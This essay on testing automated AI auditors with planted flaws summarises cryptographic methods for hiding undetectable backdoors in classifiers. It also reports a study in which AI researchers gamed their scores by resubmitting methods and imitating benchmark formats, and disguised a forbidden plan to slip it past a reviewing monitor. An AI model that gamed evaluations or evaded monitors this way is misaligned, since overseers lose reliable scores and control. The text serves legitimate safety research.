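*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to use cryptography to plant undetectable flaws in a classifier. Suppose a company trains a classifier for a client to approve or reject loans. The company secretly adds a *backdoor*, which lets anyone with a secret key reverse a decision by slightly altering the application. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient observer without the key can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one.

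Their first theorem covers every training procedure but assumes the observer can only submit inputs and read the outputs. The company adds a component that reads part of each input as a digital signature and reverses the decision if the signature is valid. If one-way functions exist, no efficient observer without the key can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Seeing some altered applications doesn't help the observer create new ones.

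An AI researcher who can read the weights might notice the component that checks signatures, because the construction doesn't hide it. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a signature checker, so the researcher could tell that the flaw was planted, even without being able to trigger it.

In their second theorem, the observer also has the weights and the training data. The theorem applies to a simple network whose first layer is random and whose second layer is trained. The company draws the random numbers from a distribution that looks ordinary but contains a hidden direction, the key. Adding the key to any input reverses the output. If certain problems about high-dimensional lattices are hard, no efficient observer can tell this network from one trained honestly. The paper gives a similar construction for another simple network, but doesn't prove that the method works for language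 models.

Such backdoors would leave no findable traces of the planting, but they would make poor planted flaws because nobody could find the flaws themselves. Suppose an AI researcher reports a flaw in 60% of naturally flawed models and 10% of sound ones. If it can't tell a model with an undetectable backdoor from a sound one, it will report a flaw in about 10% of the backdoored models too. A worse researcher that reports a flaw in 10% of all models, whatever their condition, would get about the same score.

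In the example, the same researcher reports a flaw in 60% of one group and 10% of the other, so the backdoored models are also poor copies of naturally flawed ones. A model with a good planted flaw has to be hard to tell from a *naturally flawed* model and easy enough to tell from a *sound* one. An undetectable backdoor instead makes the model hard to tell from a sound one.

Undetectable backdoors could still be of some use for scoring repairs. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that it is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it. An examiner with the key could check whether the backdoor still worked after a repair. But a researcher could pass by applying the same cleaning method to every model, so the score would not measure the researcher's ability to diagnose a problem.

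Examiners who plant flaws in the usual way are unlikely to create a cryptographically hidden one by accident. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studies backdoors that a model learns only from training labels marking which inputs should trigger the bad behaviour. If training can teach the model to recognise its triggers, an investigator with equally many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training.

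In experiments on four language models, both the model and the investigator could learn a rule based on one secret position in the text, but neither could learn a cryptographically hard rule. However, the result assumes that the investigator already has examples of triggers, and a researcher who has just received a suspicious model usually has none. It also concerns working out the rule rather than noticing that a backdoor exists.

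### Failures that nobody planted

Examiners can avoid traces of planting by using faults that models already have and that nobody trained into them on purpose. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten kinds of failure, including sycophancy, deception and social bias. For each kind, they tested several small open models on public benchmarks, kept those that scored between 0.05 and 0.9 on every benchmark for that failure, and picked the one with the most room to improve.

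Teams of five AI researchers, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then proposed ways to retrain each model and saw how their proposals scored. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on another benchmark that the AI researchers had not seen.

This shows that AI researchers can repair natural failures, but it doesn't test whether they can find them, because they were told what the failure was and which benchmarks measured it. A planted flaw can test both, because only the examiner knows what it is.

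The AI researchers also knew that their work would be scored, and a few tried to exploit this. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 cases, the AI researcher resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by luck. Others made training data that imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the AI that reviewed proposals. Chen and colleagues note that these AI researchers weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one could do more damage. Using natural failures therefore solves the problem of traces, but it doesn't stop an AI researcher from working for the score.

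Repair tasks can also reward a change that only looks like a repair. If the examiner measures the repaired model with recognisable tests, a method could raise the score by making the model better at recognising them. In experiments on larger models, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that increased evaluation awareness. This check would miss any increase that their measure of awareness failed to detect.

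### Too few natural flaws for comparison

To test whether success at finding planted flaws predicts success at finding natural ones, examiners need natural flaws that somebody has confirmed and identified. Bundt and colleagues had 50 such bugs. In alignment research, *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) used models with planted flaws because it is often unknown whether a naturally trained model is misaligned, and other influences on its behaviour are difficult to control.

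Current measures of naturalness also lack a comparison with naturally flawed models. Wang and colleagues call a model with a planted flaw natural if its reasoning and activations resemble those of the original model. But a naturally flawed model might also differ from a sound one in ways that reveal the flaw, and removing every such difference would make the planted flaw too hard to find. Researchers can't tell which differences to keep without measuring naturally flawed models.

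A handful of confirmed natural flaws would provide little evidence. If an AI researcher found three of five, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from about 15% to 95%, which is consistent with nearly any score on planted flaws. The confirmed flaws would also tend to be those that existing methods can find, so success on them would be weaker evidence that the researcher can find the flaws examiners fear most. And once a flaw is public, later models may be trained on descriptions of it and recognise it.

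Developers are best placed to collect better cases because they see misbehaviour in deployment that no one planted. One example is calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. OpenAI could mix that model in with models that have planted flaws, give them all to an AI researcher that had never read about calculator hacking, and compare how often it finds each flaw.
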